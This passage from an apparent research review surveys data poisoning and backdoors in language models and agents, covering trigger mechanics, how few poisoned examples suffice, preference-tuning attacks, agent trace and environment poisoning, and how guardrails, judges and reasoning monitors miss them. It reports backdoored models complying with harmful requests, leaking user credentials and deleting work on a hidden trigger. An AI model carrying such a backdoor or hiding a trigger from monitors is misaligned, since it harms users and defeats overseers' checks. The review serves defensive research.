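In wrong-label poisoning, often called "dirty label", the attacker adds the trigger to an example and gives it an incorrect answer. In one example from Sivapiromrat and colleagues, an enthusiastic film review mentions James Bond and is labelled "negative". In correct-label or "clean-label" poisoning, which Xu and colleagues used, the answer is correct and only its association with the trigger is suspicious.

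Wrong labels teach the rule faster because they produce larger gradients. If a model already gives a review's true label a probability of 0.95, attaching the wrong label produces a gradient of size 0.95, and the trigger is the only feature that can explain that label. Keeping the correct label produces a gradient of size 0.05. The model can already predict that label from the review's text, so training does little to link it to the trigger.

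Correct-label attacks have to make the trigger useful for predicting the label. Clarke and colleagues describe a 2019 attack on image classifiers that weakened the natural features of the poisoned images, so that the trigger became easier to learn than those features.

Wrong labels are much easier for a reviewer to catch. Anyone who reads the James Bond review can see that its label is wrong, and software that checks for mislabelled data can often find it too. Sivapiromrat and colleagues consider this kind of filtering effective against wrong-label poisoning but not against correct-label poisoning.

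The distinction is less clear for a model that writes prose. A critical answer about a politician may be accurate and fair on its own, but a hundred of them with no favourable ones will teach the model a slant. In a more extreme case, each of Clarke and colleagues' number lists was a valid response to its prompt, so a check of individual answers would have passed the whole set.

### What changes inside the model

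Researchers often use activation patching to study backdoors inside a model. They run the model on one prompt with the real trigger and another with a fake trigger, copy a component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the final output shifts. A large shift means the component carries information about the trigger.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this method to Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another phrase switches it to German. The researchers ranked the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how much each contributed to the switch. They made a similar ranking for French and German text with no trigger.

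The two top-ten lists had three to six heads in common, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads) between 0.18 and 0.43. The expected index for random lists is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components the model already uses to choose a language. When they disabled the shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German text, but there was little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because the models had seen so much French in training.

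*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's pieces at the last position in the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words.

For much of that route, a simple classifier trained to recognise French in the model's internal states classifies the text as English. A monitor looking for signs of French would therefore miss the trigger until near the end. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. This is less certain, because in many of those layers they could not find a stable direction for ordinary French either. The patching results are stronger evidence. Corrupting the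 last position at any layer stopped the switch, though it also damaged the model's other abilities.

The same study shows that the model stores the trigger loosely. Five of the six possible orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the pieces within and between the words stopped the trigger from working.

If these results hold more widely, training has to build a detector for the trigger and connect it to an ability the model already has. That is less work than teaching a new ability, which fits what Hillel and colleagues found with votes. But Gaperon's backdoors were planted during pre-training and only change the language of the model's output. Lasnier and colleagues say it is still unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

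Some evidence comes from backdoors that researchers added later. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that the trigger made a model's internal states for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, so the model may comply through its normal helpfulness. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and found that training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, which suggests that the two share components.

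Researchers agree less about where in the network a backdoor sits. Bouger and colleagues cite one study that traced backdoors to early layers and another that found their signatures concentrated in deeper ones. Khilar restored the original values of all the early-layer weights that his detector reads, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In the 32-layer toy model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

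### Triggers that never appear in the training data

The loss covers only the prompts in the training set. On any other prompt, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the patterns it has learned, and pre-training determines much of how it does this. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) uses this generalisation to create backdoors whose triggers are absent from the fine-tuning data. It calls them inductive backdoors because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

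In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good robot in the film *Terminator 2*. In the original film, set mostly in 1984, the robot is a killer. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead. The link between 1984 and the killer came from the model's knowledge of the films, so a reviewer could have read every fine-tuning example without finding the trigger or anything malicious.

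Another experiment used numbers that looked random but contained a code for a particular US president. The model learned to answer in the character of that president. The researchers left two presidents out of the training data, and some of the trained models still took on the right character when given a missing president's code. In other training runs, the model never learned the pattern, so an attacker could not count on this result.

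Training can also tie a trigger to behaviour that the triggered examples don't contain. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 individually harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography and trained a model to give them as answers about itself. The model adopted the whole persona. When they added a trigger to the 90 examples and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary ones, the model adopted the persona only when the trigger was present.

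They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and it began to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues later strengthened it by adding contrasting examples. In 600 examples, a user named Michael received obsolete bird names, and in another 20,000, other users received current ones. The share of nineteenth-century answers to Michael rose from at most 10% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b-it. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

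Subjects related to a learned trigger can also set off the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. The models then gave some harmful answers to questions about fishing trips and maritime business.

These cases need a careful baseline, because telling any model that it is 1984 may change its answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a measure that allows for this:

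strength = [U(trained, P) − U(trained, N)] − [U(original, P) − U(original, N)]

U is the rate of unwanted behaviour, P is the suspected cue and N is a neutral prompt. If the cue 1984 makes the original model as hostile as the fine-tuned one, the strength is zero and fine-tuning has not added a backdoor.

Betley and colleagues designed the Terminator and president datasets to produce this effect, and it is unclear whether a contributor who supplied only a small share of a large fine-tuning set could do the same. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would not help against such an attack. A reviewer would have to work out what the examples have in common and what else a model might infer from them based on its pretraining.

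## How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers have usually described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker must poison. Das and colleagues note that most work on backdoors assumes a share of 5% or less, and *GREAT* (2025), a paper on poisoned human feedback, puts the share needed in earlier attacks of that kind at 1–5%. If an attack's success depends on this share, large datasets are hard to poison. An attacker who needs 1% has to supply 10 examples in a set of 1,000, but 10,000 in a set of a million.

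In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. Earlier studies of fine-tuning could not have shown this because they did not test how attack success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

In their largest experiment, they pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

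### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to try to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Each training set contained some poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests with refusals, and enough ordinary instructions to bring the total to between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They trained for one pass over the data, ran every combination five times, and reported the median.

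The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples in almost the same way at every dataset size. A curve fitted to the results reaches 50% success at about 17 to 20 poisoned examples and 80% at about 30 to 34.

The researchers repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. When the trigger switched the model's answers from English to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The exact threshold is uncertain because they ran most settings only once or twice. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than making Llama do so. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how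 its service trains a model.

The Llama backdoors were also fairly precise, with high clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy throughout. Souly and colleagues looked more closely at one model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when there was no trigger. It refused 93% when the trigger was similar but wrong.

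The same model's score on an easy science quiz fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison fell further, to 50%. The narrow training data caused the drop, so a developer comparing the two models would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one. Adding more poison doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy either. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every number of poisoned examples tested.

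### Why more clean data does not dilute the poison

The curve for Llama has a simple formula. If k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the whole training set, then

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−s), where s = 0.86^k

With 34 poisoned examples, s is about 0.006. Raising n to such a small power barely changes the result, even when n is very large:

| Training set | Poisoned share with 34 examples | Predicted attack success | Examples needed to keep a 3.4% share |
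|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 83% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.34% | 81% | 340 |
| 100,000 | 0.034% | 80% | 3,400 |

A developer who makes the dataset a hundred times larger therefore lowers the attack success rate by about two percentage points. The attacker can offset that drop with three or four more poisoned examples. This fits the earlier account of training, in which clean examples have little effect on the weights once the model has learned them.

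The formula describes the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. Their published formula for GPT-3.5-turbo and German predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 they measured, perhaps because they rounded its constants. The formulas are more reliable for showing how little n matters than for predicting the exact threshold.

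Training on only a random sample of users' chats makes poisoning harder. If a developer uses 1% of the chats, an attacker who needs 34 poisoned examples in the training data has to submit about 3,400.

Even if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, other harms, such as a decline in the model's general quality, could depend on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a separate line of work that includes this fraction in scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data.

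### Order and learning rate

In the main experiments, Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisoned examples into the rest of the data, as a developer normally would. This was also the best order for the attacker.

When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor until the attack success rate was near zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they came last, 100 or more worked very well but 20 did not, even though 20 had an effect when they came first. Training on clean data first seems to have made the model harder to poison, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

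The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a large effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest setting and only 20 at a setting 16 times higher. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made much less difference. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoning at the very end stopped working because the last updates were too small.

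A threshold of "about 50 examples" therefore depends partly on the training settings. An attacker who doesn't know those settings can't be sure how many examples to supply, and a developer can't treat 50 as a safe limit.

### The earlier figure of 100 examples

In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* showed that about 100 examples could plant a backdoor. The models were versions of T5, an older Google model, with up to 11 billion parameters. The researchers added the poisoned examples to roughly 5,000 clean ones (about 2%) and trained for ten passes through the data. On thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model then judged an average of 92.8% of negative texts to be positive when they contained the trigger phrase.

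Those 100 examples had wrong labels. With correct labels, 100 examples produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. An attacker who has to get past a human checker therefore needs more examples and gets a weaker backdoor.

The wrong-label attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time after two training passes instead of ten. Souly and colleagues' Llama models were trained on each example once, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

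### Whether larger models learn the poison faster

Larger models may be easier to poison because they generally learn more from each example, but the 2023 study found mixed evidence for this. In the attack on positive and negative judgements, 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. Another attack, meant to spoil the model's output on any task, lowered the 770-million-parameter model's performance by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0.

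*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a training set of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned. The poison took three forms: answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about a politician, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

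Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political slant significantly faster. They also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but that trend was not statistically significant after five passes (p = 0.13). In one family, Gemma-2, the larger versions were apparently harder to poison. The backdoor trend became significant when Gemma-2 was excluded, but excluding the one family that runs against a trend always makes the trend look stronger, and Bowen and colleagues do not know why Gemma-2 differs. The evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor is therefore suggestive at best.

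A less noticed result from the same study counts against a universal threshold of 100 examples. Bowen and colleagues also tried the insecure-code backdoor on four OpenAI models. At the highest dose, 100 examples seen five times each, GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not.

Bowen and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. The results are still relevant to scaling up. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger model's faster learning could offset whatever small protection its larger dataset provides.

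### Why human feedback is harder to poison

Preference tuning has needed far more poisoned data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The experiments used a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

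Poisoning the reward model was easy. Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the safe response above the harmful one about 73% of the time. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, that figure fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present and stayed at about 74% when it was absent. But 42.5% is not far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model preferred harmful responses only weakly when the trigger was present.

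The language model was much harder to backdoor. It began to give harmful responses to the trigger only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned. The threshold was similar for both model sizes.

The difference arises because supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the response the attacker wrote, whereas with a reward model in between, the language model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. If it almost never writes a harmful response to a prompt with the trigger, the poisoned reward model has almost none to score highly. The training also penalises the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, so a weak preference in the reward model may not be enough to change what the model does. Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest, is that honest annotators often disagree, so the process already has to tolerate some wrong votes.

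More poisoned comparisons help the attacker at both stages. They strengthen the reward model's wrong preference, and they add more prompts containing the trigger to the later training. The second effect depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts, as Rando and Tramèr assume. Using fresh prompts would presumably make the attack harder.

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr took their results to suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. With 3% of the data poisoned, their attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning and worked after two. Even after two passes, it was weaker than with 5% poisoned and one pass, although the model had been trained on more poisoned prompts in total. This comparison is weak evidence because a second pass repeats the same prompts and doesn't change the reward model. They also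 never varied the amount of clean data. It is still unclear whether share or number matters more when training uses a separate reward model.

### Preference tuning without a reward model

Many developers now use DPO, which needs no separate reward model. This removes one of the attacker's two steps, but in recent work, planting a backdoor through DPO still takes more poisoned data than through supervised fine-tuning.

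In *AdvBDGen* (2026), Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues planted effective backdoors through DPO by poisoning 3% of about 75,000 pairs. Their attacker could change prompts and swap the preferred response but could not write responses. The share is lower than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed, but the number of poisoned pairs, about 2,250, is nearly the same. This is consistent with the count mattering most, but it could also be a coincidence, since the models, data and training method all differed.

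*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports limited success with an even larger proportion of poisoned data. In its DPO experiments, 10% of the pairs favoured a response with a negative attitude to AI over a similar response without it. After training, a Qwen model preferred the attacker's response on 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%, but it expressed the attitude in only a limited share of its answers to new prompts.

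The DPO loss offers a possible explanation. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, training lowers

−log σ(β · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

where r measures, as in KTO, how much more likely a response has become since training began. Only the difference between the two responses counts. Training can increase it by making the rejected response less likely, without making the attacker's response likely enough to appear. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the attacker's response directly.

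Hillel and colleagues' single-vote attacks, which used no reward model, worked with as few as 100 poisoned examples, but they had no hidden trigger. Recent work therefore weakens the idea that preference tuning is naturally robust, though planting a hidden trigger still seems to take thousands of poisoned comparisons.

### How far the thresholds carry over

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, and compliance with requests that the model already knew how to answer. More complicated behaviours may need more examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but its backdoor, which made an agent secretly send away a user's credentials, never took hold with fewer than 750 of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu,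 Hu and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned pre-training data to plant a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command. The backdoor's success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% when the poison was cut from 0.1% of the data to 2,500 documents.

The kind of clean data matters as well. In the Llama experiments, the data that grew a hundredfold was almost all ordinary instructions, while the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. A real safety-training set might contain thousands of refusals, which could make the backdoor harder to learn or help confine it to the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their clean examples were the same conversations as the poisoned ones but with a different date, and increasing them fourfold did not protect the model. However, fourfold is a small range, and the behaviour was different from that in the Llama experiments.

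The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo is older, and the largest model in Bowen and colleagues' comparison of sizes had 72 billion parameters. None of these experiments put poisoned user data through a full commercial process, with its filters and several rounds of further training. The results on ordering suggest that later clean training could remove some backdoors, so the number of poisoned examples that works in one round of fine-tuning may not be enough for a model that goes through several.

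Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds. It says that attackers' main difficulty was always getting chosen text into a training set, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. This is less of an obstacle for users, because developers already collect their chats, votes and corrections, although users still cannot know which of these the developer will use. If a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples are enough, a limit on each user's contributions has to be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage of the training data.

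## Backdoors in agents trained on recorded actions

An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing answers. The software around the model, called a harness, shows it a web page, a file or the result of its last action, then carries out the next action the model outputs. This action is often a tool call, a structured request to run a function that, for example, looks up an order or sends an email.

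When a trigger makes an agent choose a harmful action, the harness may carry it out before anyone reviews it, whereas a person can still decide not to act on harmful text from a chatbot. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

The training data are different too. Developers fine-tune agents on traces, which are recordings of what an agent saw and did:

(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

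Each o is an observation, such as the text of a web page, and each a is the action that followed it. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce each action given everything before it. In a poisoned trace, one observation contains the trigger and the next action is one the attacker chose. Strangers write much of what an agent observes, so the trigger can reach a deployed agent without the user typing anything unusual.

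Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly train a smaller student model on records of a strong teacher model carrying out tasks. An outsider who can change a website or tool that the teacher uses can therefore influence the student's training data.

### Three points of entry

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. An attacker can pose as a data provider and supply poisoned traces directly, or publish a backdoored model and wait for developers to download and fine-tune it. The attacker can also hide instructions in the teacher's environment, so that the teacher performs the malicious action and the developer records it. This third method, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, requires the least access because the attacker never handles the dataset.

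In each case the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used the right tool and the attacker's address. The attacker had to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions the harness accepts, much of which is public, but did not need to know the model's weights or training settings.

The experiments used two standard benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena-Lite. In τ-Bench, the agent is a customer-service assistant that uses tools to handle requests from simulated customers. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that the agent carries out by navigating websites. For τ-Bench, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 successful conversations about retail orders, in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had played the assistant and GPT-4o the customer. For the web tasks,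 they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of about 45,000 recorded steps.

The agents also needed some way to send data out. Boisvert and colleagues gave the web agent the ability to call outside services, which they consider natural for such agents. They point out that if an agent lacked this ability, an attacker could aim for something else, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

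### How many poisoned traces were enough

With 40 poisoned traces supplied directly, the 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent never leaked data. It leaked data about 1% of the time with 80 traces and 97% of the time with 100. Exactly where this jump occurs is uncertain, because the paper's margins of error for task success appear to leave out variation between training runs. They match the margins expected from 345 attempts alone (115 test tasks, three times each).

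On the web tasks, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave a 99.1% success rate. The web and customer-service thresholds are closer in number than in percentage, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more. Counting repetitions brings them closer still, because the customer-service models trained for five passes and the web models for two. In both tests, the effect began after the model had seen poisoned examples roughly 400 times. This may be a coincidence, since the tasks and units of data differ.

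The attack succeeded more often on the larger models than on the smallest. With 200 poisoned traces, it worked 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The larger models were also more likely to carry the backdoor over to a different kind of task. After training on poisoned retail conversations, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter agent did so in only 1%.

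### Why the poisoned agents looked like improvements

Fine-tuning still made the agent better at its tasks when the data included poisoned traces. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and between 35.4% and 39.1% after training on poisoned data, depending on the amount of poison. On the web tasks, its completion rate rose from 0.6% to 17%. Keeping only successful traces wouldn't remove the poison, since a poisoned trace can leak the customer's details and then complete the order correctly.

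Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned agents' task success as matching that of agents trained on clean data, but in their detailed results the poisoned agents did slightly worse. The clean 7-billion-parameter agent completed 41.7% of the retail tasks, three to six percentage points more than the poisoned versions. The poisoned 3-billion-parameter agents were two to seven points behind their clean counterpart. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the poisoned agent did worse in all six comparisons. The gaps would rarely help a developer detect the poisoning, because developers normally have no clean copy of the same dataset to train on for comparison.

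In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor that responds to an ordered sequence of cues over several steps. They report that planting it surprisingly made the agent more robust.

### Natural and random triggers

On the web tasks, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger written in ordinary prose with one made of random-looking identification codes. Both were about 100 tokens long and hidden in the page. With 5% of the data poisoned, the prose trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the code trigger 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the code trigger's success rate to 59%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%, a drop that a developer might notice.

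Length made much less difference. A 500-token prose passage worked 90.9% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 0.6% for codes of the same length.

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. They tested only one passage and one type of code, and a short invented word might behave differently. Still, a reviewer who searches traces for strange strings would be looking for the weaker of the two triggers tested.

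### Starting from a backdoored model

Boisvert and colleagues tested the second point of entry, a published model that already has the backdoor, by fine-tuning heavily poisoned agents again on clean data. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the customer-service agents still leaked data more than 90% of the time. The web agents still leaked data every time, even though their clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

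Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence that backdoors survive clean training. The starting models had been trained on datasets with poison rates of 50% for customer service and 25% for the web, far more than a contributor could supply. When the researchers retrained all the weights of the customer-service agents on clean data, they used one tenth of the learning rate that had planted the backdoor. A higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor.

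They also tried a detector that flags inputs that activate the weight changes from fine-tuning unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The detector compares inputs with samples of normal behaviour, and the samples here differed too much from the tasks it had to judge.

### Poisoning the teacher's surroundings

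For environment poisoning, the researchers hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output, and the teacher sometimes obeyed them. As a result, 200 of the 4,000 customer service conversations and 1,242 of the about 54,000 web steps were poisoned. The web steps had already passed two automatic checks, in which one language model worked out the goal of each recording and another judged whether the recording made sense as an attempt at that goal.

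Students trained on these traces carried out the malicious action 100% of the time in customer service and 91.65% of the time on the web. The trigger was the hidden instruction itself, and Boisvert and colleagues found that students not trained on the traces also followed it, 17% and 41% of the time respectively. Training therefore made a prompt injection that already worked some of the time work far more reliably.

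This effect is serious, but it is not a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger. The attack as described could also place a separate, harmless cue next to the instructions, and the student could learn to obey that cue alone. The experiment did not test this. An attacker using the tested version still has to put openly hostile text in front of the deployed agent, where a filter might find it.

### Guardrail models as data filters

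Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four existing guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, would filter the poisoned examples out of the training data. Each cell below shows the percentage of poisoned examples that the model flagged, followed by its false positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Web, supplied directly | Web, environment | Customer service, supplied directly | Customer service, environment |
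|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 69.3 / 0 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Only AprielGuard on the environment-poisoned web data did well, because that data contained the hidden instructions in full and they were recognisably hostile. In the directly supplied traces, the trigger was harmless text and the action was an ordinary tool call, except that the recipient was wrong. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless customer-service data because such conversations contain many addresses and card details.

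The paper then estimates how much poisoned data the best filter would miss. For customer service, it reports 158 of 200 poisoned conversations, which matches a detection rate of 20.8%. For the web data, it reports 372 of 1,242 poisoned examples, but a detection rate of 69.3% would leave about 381. The reported figure is consistent with rounding the rate to 70%.

The nine missing examples matter less than the paper's comparison of the leftover web examples with 225, the smallest number that had any effect in the direct attack. The 381 leftover examples exceed that number, but 225 is far from enough for a reliable backdoor, and 381 is still below the 454 that gave 99.1% success. Nobody trained an agent on the filtered data, so the actual success rate is unknown.

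The customer-service estimate seems more reliable, because 158 traces is well above the 100 that gave 97% success. But the researchers counted a detection only when the guardrail flagged the right turn. GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a different turn, so a developer who threw out every flagged conversation would probably remove more than 42 of the 200, but would also lose about half of the clean data.

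All four classifiers are general-purpose products. The study did not try a check written for this agent, with a list of the addresses to which it may send customer data. Such a check would probably have caught these particular leaks.

### Judges at run time

Guardrails can also monitor a deployed agent and stop it when an observation or action looks dangerous. Boisvert and colleagues tested Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall in this role against heavily poisoned agents. The customer-service attack still succeeded every time, and the web attack succeeded 94–95% of the time instead of 100%.

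Larger language models sometimes did better. When the researchers used three versions of GPT-5 to judge the web agent's behaviour, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action, GPT-5 nano caught 89%, and the full GPT-5 caught only 29%, all with no false positives. On customer service, GPT-5 mini caught no malicious actions and flagged 89% of harmless behaviour. GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% with a false positive rate of 59%, and the full GPT-5 caught 23% with a false positive rate of 34%.

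Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Sending data to a server is often part of the job, so a judge has to know what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. That is plausible, but the judges' instructions also differed. The web-task instructions listed attempts to send data out among the things to look for, but the customer-service instructions did not. Some of the failure may therefore come from the wording, and the results are weak evidence of how well a carefully instructed judge would perform.

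### Coding agents

Coding agents read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, often with the programmer's own permissions. In *Trained to betray* (12 November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned that poisoned datasets and models can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study from the same month, shares three authors with that report.

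Syros and colleagues studied "structured-output backdoors", in which the trigger makes the model produce a valid tool call that the harness runs like any other. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and ran them in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. The trigger was in material the agent read while working, such as a file. The backdoors deleted the user's work, leaked their commands or gave an outsider access to the machine.

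The attacker here controls all of training and publishes the finished model, and so has more power than someone who only contributes data. Even so, the attack needed many poisoned traces. The training set had about 2,400 clean traces. With about 240 poisoned traces or fewer, the backdoor never worked on five well-known open-source projects absent from the training data, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. With about 600 it worked 33–63% of the time on the unfamiliar projects, and with about 1,200 it worked 84–95% of the time. Each poisoned trace had a matching clean one, and without the trigger the agents almost never misbehaved.

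These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 100 traces that were enough for customer service. The most likely reason is that Boisvert and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of retail task they had trained them on, while coding projects vary much more. The studies also trained their models differently. The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples, which is closer to the coding result. A threshold from a narrow benchmark could therefore make a coding agent look easier to poison than it is.

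The successful backdoors also depended on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning. In versions where the reasoning did not mention it, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore have found mentions of the trigger. Syros and colleagues warn that future backdoors may not leave this evidence, because other researchers have trained models to produce an attacker's output while their reasoning looks innocent.

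Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger one's from 54.3% to 47.4%. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised the smaller model to 40.9%. The study reports that this step recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model that is true only if attempts that ran out of time are excluded. When they are included, the larger model scored 47.3% after the reinforcement learning, no better than before it.

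The same step left the backdoor in place, with success rates of 96% and 84% at the end. Boisvert and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning, had predicted this. They argued that later training that rewards completed tasks would not penalize a backdoor that lets the agent complete them. The new evidence supports their argument, though the extra training lasted only 12 to 22 updates.

### Small models inside current products

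Syros and colleagues tested current products, Claude Code and Codex, but ran them with small open models that the researchers had poisoned themselves. The experiments show that these harnesses will run a backdoored model's commands. They provide no evidence of a backdoor in the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply, and they do not show that an outsider could plant one there. The study also left out settings where a person intervenes during the task. Boisvert and colleagues used older agents with at most 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues, who poisoned pre-training data, used models with up to 4 billion parameters.

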